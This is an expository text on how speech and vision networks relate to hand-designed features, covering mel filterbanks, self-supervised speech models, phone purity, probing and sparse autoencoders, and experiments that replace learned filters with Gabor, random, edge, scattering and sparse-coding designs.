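Most speech recognisers still use fixed log-mel features. Vieting and colleagues call them arguably the most common input for speech recognition, and *MelT* (2026), which presents a faster way to compute them, notes that their basic design has been stable for four decades. Whisper, OpenAI's 2022 recogniser, takes 80 log-mel channels as input, or 128 in a later version, and many newer systems reuse its encoder.

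Other models learn from the waveform. Wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT, which Meta's researchers trained on large amounts of unlabelled speech, begin with a stack of convolutional layers. Moshi, a 2024 spoken-conversation model from the French laboratory Kyutai, uses a learned codec, a network that compresses sound into a sequence of codes and can rebuild the sound from them. Log-mel features are less convenient for rebuilding sound because they discard the phase of each wave. The companies behind the leading commercial voice models of 2026 mostly do not publish this part of their designs, so outsiders cannot tell how many still use mel.

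One reason to keep log-mel is that learned filters overfit more easily, adapting to accidental details of the training recordings. Vieting, Kannen and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Regularizing Learnable Feature Extraction for Automatic Speech Recognition*, using 311 hours of telephone conversations. The word error rate on their final test was 12.4 percent with learned filters and 11.5 percent with log-mel.

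Part of the trouble was a standard training technique that hides blocks of neighbouring channels so that the network cannot rely on any one of them. In a mel spectrogram, neighbouring channels hold neighbouring frequencies, so hiding a block removes a whole frequency band. Learned filters come in an arbitrary order, so hiding a block leaves scattered gaps. Vieting and colleagues therefore hid parts of the sound before it reached the filters, and also varied the tempo of the recordings. The error rate with learned filters fell to 11.3 percent, close to the best log-mel result of 11.2 percent.

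Learned filters also make training take longer. In the LibriSpeech experiments, the increase ranged from 6 to 106 percent, depending on the design. Schlüter and Gutenbrunner measured how many one-second clips each front end processed per second during training. The original LEAF processed 250, their fastest version 9,251 and the fixed mel filterbank 85,367.

The extra computation for learned filters is easier to justify when there are several microphones. A sound reaches them at slightly different times, which helps a recogniser separate a speaker from noise in another direction, but log-mel features discard these timing differences. With eight simulated microphones, Weiss reports a word error rate of 21.1 percent for 128 learned filters and 22.0 percent for log-mel features.

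### Where learned filters depart from mel

Learned filters match the mel scale most closely in networks that learn to recognise words, and the match is closer in the filters' spacing than in their widths. In *Acoustic Modeling from Frequency-Domain Representations of Speech*, Ghahremani, Hadian and colleagues trained filters on 300 hours of telephone conversations and fitted a formula to their centre frequencies. By that formula, a quarter of the filters lie below about 390 Hz, half below 1,000 Hz and three quarters below 1,970 Hz. The mel formula, applied to the same range of 0 to 4,000 Hz, gives about 430, 1,110 and 2,220 Hz. They do not report the filters' starting frequencies, which weakens the evidence somewhat.

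The learned filters had quite different widths from mel filters. In a mel filterbank, each triangle ends at the centre of its neighbour, so the filters get narrower as engineers add more of them. The learned filters kept the same widths whether there were 40, 100 or 200, and at 100 they were wider than mel filters and overlapped more. They also gave a lower word error rate, 14.3 percent compared with 15.1 for log-mel. The rule for where the triangles end was a convenience, and Ghahremani and colleagues point out that nobody had properly optimised it.

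The mel scale seems to suit some languages less well than others. *Cross-Cultural Bias in Mel-Scale Representations* (2026) compared fixed filterbanks in otherwise identical networks. Replacing mel with ERB spacing, another scale based on human hearing, reduced the error rate from 31.2 to 26.4 percent for tonal languages, in which pitch distinguishes words, but only from 18.7 to 17.8 percent for non-tonal languages. ERB spacing devotes more filters to low frequencies than mel does, as did the filterbank that Sainath and colleagues trained on English.

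For other tasks, the useful frequencies may be higher. *Frequency Dynamic Convolutions for Sound Event Detection* (2025) reports that in tests of whether two recordings come from the same speaker, learned filters consistently outperformed mel filters, particularly when the learned filters became narrow at high frequencies, where mel filters are widest.

Even a good match with the mel scale explains only a small part of a speech recogniser. The network of Sainath and colleagues had about 19 million parameters, and 16,000 of them, less than 0.1 percent, were in the filterbank.

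## Phonetic categories inside speech networks

A filter that passes one frequency band does not provide enough information to distinguish "bat" from "pat", because the difference depends on how the energy in several bands changes over tens of milliseconds. Linguists call the sound units that distinguish words phonemes, and the individual sounds that speakers produce phones. If a speech network forms phonetic categories, they must appear in the layers after the filterbank.

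Nagamine, Seltzer and Mesgarani (2015), in *Exploring how deep neural networks form phonemic categories*, looked for phonetic categories in a network trained to recognise phonemes. They found units in every hidden layer that responded selectively to phonetic features, and this selectivity became more explicit in deeper layers. Some units preferred a manner of articulation, which is how the speaker obstructs the air (completely for [t], with a narrow gap for [s]). Others preferred a place of articulation, such as the lips for [p]. Different units that preferred the same feature responded to different ways of pronouncing it.

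The labels in that experiment identified phonemes but not their manner or place of articulation, so the network learned those groupings without labels for them. The harder question is whether a network also forms phoneme categories when it is trained without phoneme labels.

### Training without transcripts

Baevski, Zhou and colleagues (2020), in *wav2vec 2.0*, trained a network on recordings alone:

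1. Seven convolutional layers turn the waveform into a list of numbers every 20 milliseconds. Each list covers 25 milliseconds of sound.
2. The program hides about 49 percent of these time steps, in stretches that average 299 milliseconds.
3. Two learned codebooks of 320 entries each supply the targets. For every step, the program picks the best entry from each codebook, which allows 102,400 combinations.
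4. A transformer processes the visible steps and produces a list c for each hidden one. It has to pick out the true target q from among 100 wrong ones, which come from other hidden steps in the same recording.

The loss for a hidden step is

L = −log [exp(sim(c, q)/0.1) / Σ exp(sim(c, q̃)/0.1)]

where sim is cosine similarity and the sum runs over all 101 candidates q̃. If the similarity is 0.8 for the true target and 0.3 for every wrong one, the true target gets a probability of 2,981/(2,981 + 2,009), or about 60 percent. A second term in the loss rewards the network for using all the codebook entries. Because the wrong targets come from the same speaker and microphone, recognising the voice is of little help.

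After training on 53,200 hours of such recordings, the larger version needed only ten minutes of transcribed speech (48 recordings) to reach a word error rate of 4.8 percent on clean audiobooks, when combined with a separate language model trained on text. Even so, ten minutes is far too little to learn the sounds of English from scratch, so the network must already have formed useful categories.

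Hsu, Bolte and colleagues (2021) trained HuBERT to predict which cluster each hidden frame of speech belonged to. To make the clusters, they computed 13 MFCCs and their rates of change for every frame, then sorted similar frames into 100 groups. For a second round of training, they sorted the activity of the network's sixth layer into 500 clusters and used these as the targets. HuBERT's training therefore uses no phoneme labels, but it begins with a hand-designed feature, the MFCC.

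Hiding the frames was essential. In a shorter experiment with MFCC clusters, the word error rate was 17.9 percent when the network predicted only hidden frames and 96.4 percent when it predicted only visible ones. A network can predict visible frames by imitating the clustering, but for hidden frames it has to use the surrounding speech.

### Phone purity

To find out whether clusters correspond to phones, researchers align each recording with its transcript, label every frame with a phone, and count how often each cluster coincides with each phone. Here is an invented example with 100 frames:

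| Phone | Cluster A | Cluster B | Cluster C | Cluster D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [a] | 25 | 15 | 0 | 0 |
| [s] | 0 | 5 | 25 | 0 |
| [t] | 5 | 0 | 5 | 20 |

Phone purity is the share of frames that would get the right label if we named each cluster after its most common phone. In the example, it is (25 + 15 + 25 + 20)/100 = 0.85. Cluster purity is the share of frames that fall in their phone's largest cluster, which is (25 + 25 + 20)/100 = 0.70. It is lower because the frames of [a] are split between two clusters, A and B. Merging them would raise cluster purity to 0.85 and leave phone purity unchanged.

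Phone purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, and would be perfect if every frame had its own cluster, so comparisons need the same number of clusters. *DinoSR* (2023), which introduces a similar speech model, used 256 clusters throughout. Phone purity was 0.30 for MFCCs, 0.60 for HuBERT after its first round of training and 0.61 after its second. Cluster purity rose from 0.06 for MFCCs to 0.15 for HuBERT. *CoBERT* (2022) gives HuBERT a higher phone purity, 0.67, and a lower cluster purity, 0.11, a pattern that using more clusters would produce.

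HuBERT's clusters match phones about twice as well as the MFCC clusters that started its training, but they would still mislabel nearly four frames in ten. Their low cluster purity is less damaging than it looks, because dividing 256 clusters evenly among English's roughly 40 phones would give each phone about six clusters, each holding about 0.16 of its frames. HuBERT appears to form categories finer than phones, much like the units Nagamine and colleagues found, which each covered one version of a phonetic feature.

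### From sounds to words

Pasad, Chou and Livescu (2021), in *Layer-wise Analysis of a Self-supervised Speech Representation Model*, measured what each layer of wav2vec 2.0 contains. They compared the layers with mel filterbank features using canonical correlation analysis, which finds the weighted sums of two sets of measurements that correlate most strongly. The last convolutional layers and the first transformer layers correlated strongly with these features (above 0.75 in the large models), although the network takes the raw waveform as input.

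Pasad and colleagues found that information about phones peaked around layers 6 and 7 of the 12-layer version of the model. In the 24-layer version, it peaked at layer 11 and again at layers 18 and 19. Word identity was clearest in layers 12 to 18 of the 24-layer version, and word meaning, which they measured by comparison with word lists learned from text, was clearest in layers 14 to 16. The last layers became more like the input again, presumably because the network has to identify hidden pieces of its own input. Pasad and colleagues used these findings to change how they adapted the model to speech recognition, and its accuracy improved when transcribed speech was scarce.

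*Comparative layer-wise analysis of self-supervised speech models* (Pasad, Shi and Livescu, 2022) extended the analysis to 11 models. HuBERT and its relatives concentrated phone and word information in higher layers than wav2vec 2.0 did. The difference seems to come mainly from the training target, since HuBERT predicts clusters from a deeper layer. In a control network with random weights, the same analysis showed little change in activity from layer to layer, so the network's design alone does not explain the pattern.

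### Adding and subtracting speech sounds

The sounds [b] and [p] differ in voicing, which is whether the vocal folds vibrate, and so do [d] and [t]. Choi, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *[b] = [d]*, tested whether networks represent this shared difference as a direction. They took the activity for [p], added the activity for [d] and subtracted that for [t]. The test succeeded if the result was more similar to [b] than other phones were on average, though less similar than one [b] is to another. They ran it on hundreds of such groups of four, covering 19 phonetic features:

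| Representation | English | 95 other languages |
|---|---|---|
| HuBERT | 94% | 45% |
| WavLM, a relative of HuBERT | 92% | 93% |
| wav2vec 2.0 | 61% | 39% |
| MFCC | 19% | 19% |
| Log-mel | 0% | 0% |

All three networks had trained only on English, and 68 percent of the tests in other languages involved at least one sound that English lacks, so WavLM's result is good evidence of general phonetic structure. HuBERT's result is much weaker outside English.

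Linguists described voicing and nasality long before these networks existed, and Chin-Hui Lee had proposed building detectors for them by hand. The networks learn the same categories in deep layers, where the arguments about photograph statistics and band-pass filters do not apply. The poor scores for MFCCs and log-mel features show that the structure is not simply present in the usual designed features.

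Choi and colleagues also added the voicing direction, at different strengths, to WavLM's activity for a recording and converted the result back into sound. The voicing changed gradually, as expected. But a separately trained network did the conversion, so the experiment does not show that WavLM itself uses the direction. *Phone Segmentation and Recognition through Phonological Activation Mapping* (2026) uses such directions to locate and identify phones in recordings.

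### Laughter, alarms and the end of speech

Sparse autoencoders have found features unrelated to phonemes. In *AudioSAE*, Aparin, Sadekova and colleagues (2026) trained them on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper, with 6,144 features per layer. Individual features responded to laughter, whispering, sighs and sneezing, and two HuBERT features marked the beginning and end of speech. Captions written by another model suggested features for ringing alarms, birdsong and guitars. That model could not describe speech in much detail, and captioned a feature for the syllable "ba" as "a man is speaking".

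They also named features after phonemes and reported 92 percent accuracy for Whisper and 89 percent for HuBERT. This test was lenient, because it counted a frame as correct if any one of its active features had the right label. In a harder test, they had to remove 1,152 features, about 19 percent of the total, to erase the letter "A". The other vowels were still recognized until more than 27 percent of the features had been removed. The vowel is therefore partly separate from the others, but it is spread across many features.

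The features depended heavily on the model. In the last layer, about half of HuBERT's features reappeared when Aparin and colleagues trained a second autoencoder from a different random start, but only 180 of 6,144, or 3 percent, had a counterpart in Whisper. This counts against the idea that all good speech networks learn the same features. However, the two models learned from different recordings and for different tasks, so more similar networks may still have similar features.

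### Information that a model does not use

A probe can detect phones in a layer even if the network does not need them. The probe is itself a trained classifier, and a flexible one may learn to produce the right labels from almost any detailed input. In 2019, John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed using a control task to check for this. The researcher gives each word an arbitrary label, keeps it the same wherever the word occurs, and trains the same kind of probe to predict it. If the probe scores 95 percent on the real labels and 90 percent on the arbitrary ones, most of its success may be memorisation.

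Controls of this kind don't test whether a network uses the information that a probe finds. Whisper sometimes writes fluent sentences for recordings that contain no speech. Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Transcription*, collected such recordings and trained probes on the part of Whisper that writes the text. From layer 10 to layer 28, the probes separated speech from non-speech without error, although Whisper had transcribed both. The speech and the other sounds came from different collections, so differences in recording conditions may have helped the probes somewhat.

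Peng and Nuchged (2026), in *Represented but Ignored*, found a similar gap in four models that answer questions about recordings. They used sentences with the same words but a different tone of voice, such as a question and a statement. In eight of eleven combinations of model and task, they could use a probe to read the correct category from the model's late layers. In seven, the model still answered worse than when it was given a written description of the tone. A probe trained on shuffled labels recovered almost no information, and probes on most of the trained audio encoders did much better than probes on untrained ones, so the categories were not an artefact of probing.

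To test whether this information could affect the model's answers, researchers took the average difference in internal activity between, say, questions and statements and added it to the model's activity. The answers shifted as predicted every time, but the edit made one answer more likely in general and did not selectively correct mistakes. This shows that later layers can respond to the added difference, but not how they normally reach a decision.

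To reduce Whisper's false detections of speech, Aparin and colleagues adjusted the 100 features that best predicted them. The share of non-speech recordings that Whisper classified as speech fell from 37 to 11 percent, while the word error rate on real speech rose only from 5.1 to 5.5 percent. Tripling the strength of the adjustment raised the word error rate to 98.4 percent, so they could not infer a safe strength just from knowing which features to adjust.

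*Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026) describes a more exact test for a model that repeats words. The researchers alter the model's internal activity as if one phoneme had been replaced, then check whether the unchanged output stage produces the whole new sequence. They use only sequences that the model repeats correctly before the edit, so a failure points to the edit rather than to a word the model could not repeat anyway.

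### Distorted speech

If networks and people recognised speech in the same way, we could predict a network's mistakes from our own. In *Successes and critical failures of neural networks in capturing human-like speech recognition*, Adolfi, Bowers and Poeppel (2022) tested this with distortions that psychologists had already tried on listeners. They cut recordings into short pieces, altered each piece and compared how word errors changed with the size of the pieces or the strength of the distortion.

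The networks handled several distortions much as people do. People easily follow speech that has been cut into pieces of up to about 50 milliseconds, with each piece played backwards, and the networks also coped at that scale. People and networks failed in similar ways when the samples within each piece were shuffled, when the speech was much too fast or slow, and when its spectrogram was made coarse, like a pixelated photograph. The networks differed from one another when noise or silence replaced some of the pieces. A self-supervised transformer that worked from the waveform was the closest to human listeners.

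Every network failed on repackaged speech, which is speech that has been sped up and split into pieces with silence between them. For example, a 250-millisecond piece is sped up threefold, to 83 milliseconds, and followed by 167 milliseconds of silence, so that the pieces arrive at their original pace. People understand much more of very fast speech when these silences are added, but the networks got worse with every increase in silence.

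Adolfi and colleagues point out that the similarities may only reflect where the information lies in speech, since any good recogniser has to use it. The networks' shared failure on repackaged speech is more informative. The researchers attribute it to something missing from the networks' design, such as the brain's rhythms, and doubt that more training would fix it. They did not test this by training a network on such speech, and their networks date from 2022 or earlier, so current recognisers might do better.

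Phone purity could not have predicted this failure, because it describes ordinary speech one frame at a time, whereas repackaging tests how a system joins pieces of sound over a few hundred milliseconds. Probes can help with a narrower kind of prediction. Glazer and colleagues trained one to distinguish Whisper's perfect transcriptions from its worst, and it was right 93 percent of the time on audiobooks and 88 percent on a more varied collection. However, the probe needs Whisper's internal activity at the end of the transcription, so engineers can use it to flag an error but not to predict which recordings will cause one.

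## Experiments that put designed parts in place of learned ones

If the first layer of a vision network contains Gabor filters, an engineer should be able to replace that layer with textbook Gabor filters and get a network that works about as well. Speech engineers have in effect run this experiment for years, since most recognisers still combine a fixed mel filterbank with a trained network. Vision researchers have gone beyond the first layer, replacing the filters in every layer, the design of the whole network, the later layers and, in one case, the weights of a single circuit.

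### Gabor filters in the first layer

A mild form of the experiment keeps the Gabor formula and lets training choose its parameters. This severely restricts what the filters can learn, since a Gabor filter has five parameters at any size, while an ordinary 11 by 11 filter has 121 weights per colour channel. *Gabor Layers Enhance Network Robustness* (2019) reports that networks with such layers came close to standard accuracy on several collections of photographs, and sometimes exceeded it. They were also more robust, meaning that small disturbances to an image changed their answers less often.

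In 2020 Joel Dapello, Tiago Marques and colleagues built a front end of fixed Gabor filters whose widths and orientations follow measurements of cells in the primate primary visual cortex. It also adds random noise to its outputs, as real neurons do. In 2022 Benjamin Evans, Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers used fixed filters modelled on cells in the retina and the cortex. Both groups found that the biologically inspired filters made networks more robust.

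Later experiments tested which properties of these front ends make networks more robust. *Matching the Neuronal Representations of V1 is Necessary to Improve Robustness* (2023) compared Gabor filters whose parameters follow biological measurements with Gabor filters whose parameters were drawn from a uniform distribution. On a reduced version of ImageNet, accuracy on corrupted images was 8.72 percent lower in relative terms with the uniform parameters, so an accuracy of 30 percent would fall to about 27 percent. The mix of filter widths and orientations therefore matters, as well as the Gabor shape.

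*Wavelets Beat Monkeys at Adversarial Robustness* (2023) tested a harder kind of disturbance, in which an attacker calculates the small change to an image that will do the most damage. Without the noise, the Gabor filters gave no protection against strong attacks. Noise combined with fixed random filters gave a little protection against a weak attack but failed against one of the strong ones. So the benefit Dapello and colleagues found came from the filters and the noise together, not from the Gabor shape alone.

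### Random filters as a control

Random filters are the essential control for all these experiments. If a network works equally well with random filters, its success with Gabor filters is poor evidence that the Gabor shape matters. In 2009, Kevin Jarrett and colleagues tried random filters in a network with one convolutional layer and a linear classifier. *On Random Weights and Unsupervised Feature Learning* (Saxe, Koh and colleagues, 2011) recounts that this network recognised 53 percent of the pictures in Caltech101, a collection with 101 categories. Training the filters raised this only to 54.2 percent.

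Saxe and colleagues worked out why. Their network slides a filter over a region of the image, squares the results and adds them up. If the region wraps round like the ring of pixels, the sum depends only on how strong each wave is in the filter f and in the image x:

p(x) ∝ Σₖ |f̂(k)|² · |x̂(k)|²

where f̂(k) and x̂(k) are the strengths of the wave with k cycles. For an image with a fixed total energy, p is largest when all the energy is in the wave that is strongest in the filter.

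On a ring of four pixels, the filter (2, −1) has a squared strength of 1 for the constant pattern, 5 for the one-cycle waves and 9 for the two-cycle wave. The unit therefore responds most to (1, −1, 1, −1), although nobody chose the filter to detect stripes. It also tolerates shifts, because the sum doesn't depend on the wave's position. A network can therefore respond most strongly to stripes and tolerate small movements before training, because of how people arranged its layers.

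Training still helped on small greyscale photographs in ten categories, where the best network with trained filters classified 59.5 percent correctly and the best with random filters 53.2 percent. But many trained networks did worse than networks with random filters and a better choice of filter size and pooling. On NORB, a collection of photographs of toys, a network with random filters reached 95.2 percent, slightly above the 94.4 percent that Jarrett's group had reported for a trained convolutional network.

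In *The Power of Linear Combinations* (2023), Gavrikov and Keuper froze filters at random values throughout modern deep networks and trained everything else, including the one-pixel filters that mix channels. On ImageNet, most architectures lost between 3 and 8 percentage points of accuracy, but ResNet-18 lost 35.

The difference lies in what comes after each random filter. Most of the designs that did well have a mixing step there, and a weighted sum of the outputs of several filters is the same as the output of one filter whose weights are the weighted sum. For instance, (1, 3, 2) and (2, 1, −1) look like nothing in particular, but

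0.2 · (1, 3, 2) − 0.6 · (2, 1, −1) = (−1, 0, 1)

which is HOG's gradient filter. With nine independent filters of 3 by 3 pixels, a network can build any 3 by 3 filter. ResNet-18 has no mixing step in most of its layers, so it has to use the random filters much as they are.

Gavrikov and Keuper confirmed this by adding a mixing step to every layer of a version of ResNet-18 and increasing the number of filters that feed it:

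| Filters per output channel | Random filters | Learned filters |
|---|---|---|
| No added mixing step | 37.85% | 72.60% |
| 1 | 61.28% | 71.82% |
| 8 | 71.30% | 71.88% |
| 64 | 72.46% | 71.94% |

The strong result for random filters in the last row requires many more trainable weights. In a layer with c input and c output channels, ordinary 3 by 3 filters have 9c² trainable weights, whereas the mixing step with 64 filters per channel has 64c². With 8 filters per channel, the random version has about as many trainable weights as the original and is 1.3 points behind it.

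Larger filters are harder to rebuild by summing random ones. Learned 9 by 9 filters varied mostly near the centre, while sums of random filters varied equally everywhere and never became as sharp. The accuracy gap between learned and random filters on small photographs grew with filter size, but combining enough random filters closed it at every size tested.

Chowers and Weiss had found something similar when they froze the first layer of deep networks. A network that does well with random filters may still use structured ones, because training could rebuild them in the mixing weights. The control shows that accuracy alone is a poor guide to which filters a network needs.

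### Sixteen edge filters in every layer

Linse, Barth and Martinetz (2024), in *Convolutional Neural Networks Do Work with Pre-defined Filters*, replaced the spatial filters in every layer of ResNet-18 with the same 16 edge filters. Each is 3 by 3 pixels, its weights add up to zero, and together they cover horizontal, vertical and diagonal edges. Each channel passes through one of these filters, the program replaces negative results with zero, and trained one-pixel filters mix the channels. The network has 1.46 million trainable numbers, 13 percent as many as ResNet-18. Both networks learned each task from scratch:

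| Photographs | 16 edge filters | ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Caltech101 (objects) | 65.6% | 57.2% |
| Flowers102 | 80.7% | 73.4% |
| Aircraft models | 75.5% | 73.3% |
| Car models | 77.1% | 77.9% |
| CIFAR-10 (small pictures) | 92.2% | 94.3% |
| Bird species | 53.0% | 58.5% |

The control was again a set of random filters. On the flower photographs, 16 fixed random filters gave 74.0 percent, well below the edge filters but about level with ResNet-18. When training could adjust the filters, those that started as random filters reached 74.5 percent and those that started as edge filters reached 80.1 percent. So training produced filters as good as the edge filters only when it started from them. Similarly, in Zeghidour's experiment with five hours of speech, learned filters matched mel features only when they started as mel filters.

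This is the best evidence in this group that a designed shape can matter, but it comes from small collections. The Caltech101 test used 20 training pictures per category, and a network with few adjustable numbers has an advantage when examples are scarce. ResNet-18 performed best on the largest collection, CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures. Linse and colleagues left tests on ImageNet to future work.

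The result on flowers also depended on an old technique, a slight blur applied before some of the steps where the network skips every second pixel. Skipping pixels can turn fine detail into false patterns, an effect called aliasing that Zeiler and Fergus had seen in AlexNet. Without the blur, the edge-filter network reached only 72.4 percent, below ResNet-18. Blurring made no significant difference to ResNet-18 itself. Linse and colleagues infer that ordinary networks learn to deal with aliasing and must use some of their capacity to do so.

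They conclude that deep networks get their power mainly from learning how to combine filters. Their feature visualisations support this, since channels deep in the edge-filter network produced pictures of flowers and faces. The network learned these features even though people had chosen every spatial filter in it. Understanding how it recognises a water lily would therefore require studying the learned mixing weights.

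### Scattering networks

Stéphane Mallat, a French mathematician who helped to develop the theory of wavelets, designed a network whose structure and filters both follow from a stated aim. He wanted features that barely change when an image shifts or stretches slightly, but that keep as much other information as possible. His scattering transform works as follows:

1. Convolve the image x with a bank of wavelets ψ, which are Gabor-like filters of several widths and orientations. Each wavelet is a pair of filters whose stripes are a quarter of a cycle apart.
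2. Combine the outputs a and b of each pair into √(a² + b²). This keeps the strength of the local pattern and discards its phase, so a small shift changes little.
3. Average the result over a neighbourhood with a smooth window φ. These averages are the first set of features.
4. Averaging removes fine detail, so apply the wavelets again to the maps from step 2, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

In symbols, where the bars stand for step 2 and ∗ for convolution, a second-layer feature is

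S₂ = | |x ∗ ψ₁| ∗ ψ₂ | ∗ φ

Wavelets cope with small distortions better than the pure waves of a Fourier transform because they have wider bands at high frequencies. Shrinking a picture by 1 percent moves a pattern of 10 cycles to about 10.1 and one of 100 cycles to about 101, so high frequencies move much further. With wider bands there, the moved pattern mostly stays within the same band. Mallat proved that the features change at most in proportion to the size of the distortion. A mel filterbank also has wider bands at high frequencies, and gains some of the same stability when speakers differ in size.

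Every step therefore has a known purpose, and only the final classifier needs training. In 2013, Joan Bruna and Mallat reported an error rate of 0.43 percent on handwritten digits, which was competitive with trained networks. The method did less well on photographs. A version that also handled rotation reached about 82 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10 in 2015, when the best trained networks were well above 90 percent.

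Networks that combined designed and learned parts did better. In 2017 Edouard Oyallon, Eugene Belilovsky and Sergey Zagoruyko put a scattering transform in front of a trained ten-layer ResNet. Its top-5 error rate on ImageNet was 11.4 percent, close to that of an ordinary 18-layer ResNet. In 2022 Florentin Guth, John Zarka and Mallat used fixed wavelets at every stage and trained only the mixing of channels. Their networks matched the accuracy of ResNets of similar depth.

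Scattering thus explains very well how a vision network handles position. The gap on photographs closed when training determined how the channels were combined, which is also the learned part of the edge-filter network. Mallat's theorem covers shifts and distortions, but not which combinations of patterns identify an object such as a dog.

### Layers derived from sparse coding

Elad's proposal to derive a network's layout from older algorithms rests on a model that he developed with Vardan Papyan and Yaniv Romano in 2017. It adds levels to the sparse coding of Olshausen and Field, in which an image X is a sum of a few patterns from a dictionary D₁ with strengths Γ₁. Here the list Γ₁ is itself a sum of a few patterns from a second dictionary, and so on:

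X = D₁Γ₁, Γ₁ = D₂Γ₂, …

so that edges might combine into curves and curves into parts of objects. The simplest way to estimate the first strengths is to measure how well each pattern matches the image, subtract a threshold β and replace negative results with zero:

Γ₁ ≈ ReLU(D₁ᵀX − β)

where ReLU stands for that replacement. This is exactly the calculation of a convolutional layer, with the patterns as filters and −β as the constant. In the earlier example of fur, wheels and grass, the activity (3, 4) gives matches of 3, 4 and 5. A threshold of 4.5 leaves 0, 0 and 0.5, which picks out grass but greatly underestimates its strength of 5. Better algorithms repeat the step and correct the error, which adds layers to the network.

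On this account, the filters are a dictionary, the constants remove weak matches and the zeros make the description short. The theory also says when a description is unique. If no two patterns have a similarity above μ, a description with fewer than ½(1 + 1/μ) active patterns in each neighbourhood is the only one that sparse. For μ = 0.1 the limit is 5.5, so the guarantee covers up to five active patterns per neighbourhood. Filters in trained networks are often much more similar than that, so the guarantee may not apply to them.

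In 2022 Xili Dai, Yi Ma and colleagues put sparse-coding layers into ResNets and obtained about the same accuracy on ImageNet as with ordinary layers. This result supports the sparse-coding model as an explanation of what a layer does. However, the layers' dictionaries are still learned in training, and the derivation does not show what any of the patterns in them mean.

### CRATE

Ma's group applied the same approach to transformers. In CRATE, which Yaodong Yu, Sam Buchanan and colleagues introduced in 2023, each layer is meant to improve a measure called sparse rate reduction:

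R(Z) − R_c(Z; U) − λ‖Z‖₀

Z holds the lists of numbers that represent an image's patches. R(Z) is roughly the number of bits needed to record all the lists to a given precision, and R_c is the corresponding number of bits when each list is recorded with respect to a few simple subspaces U. The last term counts the nonzero numbers. A good representation is spread out as a whole, compact within each subspace and mostly zeros.

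One layer takes two steps towards this goal. The first lowers R_c. It projects every patch's list onto each subspace, compares the projections and moves similar ones closer together. This turns out to be a form of attention, the operation by which a transformer passes information between patches. An ordinary transformer uses three separate matrices for this step and CRATE uses one, since the derivation calls for only one. The second step makes the lists sparser with a dictionary D:

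Z → ReLU(Z + ηDᵀ(Z − DZ) − ηλ)

where η is the step size. It takes the place of the small fully connected network in an ordinary transformer layer.

The derivation gives a reason for including both operations and for their order. Training with labels determines the subspaces and the dictionary, just as it determines the weights of an ordinary transformer. Researchers still have to inspect a particular subspace to learn what it represents.

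CRATE was at first slightly less accurate than ordinary transformers. A model with about 23 million parameters reached 70.8 percent on ImageNet, compared with 72.4 percent for a standard vision transformer of nearly the same size. A 2024 version, CRATE-α, reached 85.1 percent after training on much more data. To make the model scale, its designers enlarged the dictionary, used a second dictionary for part of the calculation and added a shortcut connection around the sparse step. With these changes, the layer follows the original derivation less strictly.

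In 2025 Ziyang Wu and colleagues used a related objective to derive a different attention step. The computation it needs grows in proportion to the number of patches, rather than with the square of that number as in ordinary attention. This is a good sign for the approach, because an explanation is more useful when it leads to a new design than when it only redescribes an old one.

### BagNets

Wieland Brendel and Matthias Bethge simplified the later layers instead. Many of the older systems that matched image patches to a list of typical patterns only counted the matches and ignored where in the picture they occurred. Researchers called this a bag of features. In 2019 Brendel and Bethge built a network, BagNet, that decides in much the same way:

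1. Take a ResNet-50 and replace most of its 3 by 3 filters with one-pixel filters, so that even the deepest unit receives information from a patch of only 33 by 33 pixels.
2. Compute a score for every category from each patch separately.
3. Average the scores over all patches and choose the category with the highest average.

If three patches give "dog" scores of 4, 1 and −2, the average is 1, and it stays 1 if the patches are rearranged. The average therefore doesn't depend on whether the ears are above the nose, unless both fit in one patch.

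BagNet's top five predictions included the correct category for 87.6 percent of ImageNet photographs, compared with about 93 percent for an ordinary ResNet-50. With patches of 17 by 17 pixels, BagNet performed about as well as AlexNet.

BagNet's decisions are unusually easy to interpret because the final score is a plain average of patch scores, so each patch's contribution is visible. For the tench, a large freshwater fish, some of the most important patches showed human fingers, since anglers often hold up their catch for the camera. An engineer who knows this can predict that the network may misclassify a tench in a river, or fingers holding something else. But the part of the network that turns a patch into scores is still a deep learned network, and it is no easier to interpret than before.

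Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks work in a similar way by scrambling photographs to preserve local textures but not the arrangement of the objects. The top-five accuracy of VGG-16, a standard network, fell only from 90.1 to 79.4 percent, although people would struggle with such pictures. This is better evidence about ordinary networks than BagNet's score, which shows only that local patches are enough for most of ImageNet.

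### Curve detectors by hand

In the experiments described so far, researchers trained at least part of each network around the designed parts. Nick Cammarata, Chris Olah and others at OpenAI instead tried to describe what one group of learned units computes and then reproduce it without training. They chose ten units in the fifth layer of InceptionV1 that seemed to respond to curves, each at a different orientation.

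Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, first checked whether the units they described as curve detectors respond to curves. Cammarata sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves, imperfect curves, opposing curves and unrelated images, without seeing how strongly one of the units had responded to them. The strongest responses were almost all to curves. But weak responses are far more common, and when the researchers weighted each response by its size, curves and imperfect curves accounted for about 55 percent of the unit's total activity. Some of the remainder came from faint curves that Cammarata had missed.

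Cammarata and colleagues also drew artificial curves, varying the radius, orientation, colour and brightness. Some simple drawings produced responses 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs. The units responded to curves with a wide range of radii, and colour and brightness made little difference. But barely visible changes to a drawing could also move a response by several standard deviations, so "detects curves of this orientation" summarises a unit's behaviour well but doesn't reliably predict its exact output. The units also respond to short lines at right angles to the curve, like the teeth of a comb, and the researchers could not determine why.

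*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) then traced the calculation through the weights. Gabor filters feed units for short line segments, which feed units for longer lines and small curves, and these feed the curve detectors. At each stage the positive weights follow the line or curve, as in the example from *Zoom In*. The circuit has about 50,000 weights, but most of its units are rotated copies of one another, so a researcher who understands one can work out the rest by rotating it. This symmetry reduces the amount to explain by a factor of roughly 50.

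One of the researchers wrote a small Python program that sets the weights from these rules, without using the original values. Olah (2020) describes the result in *An Introduction to Circuits in CNNs* as a reimplementation of hundreds of units over five layers. The hand-written detectors responded to artificial curves of many radii and orientations approximately as the learned ones do. They worked less well with varied colours and textures, which the rules had left out.

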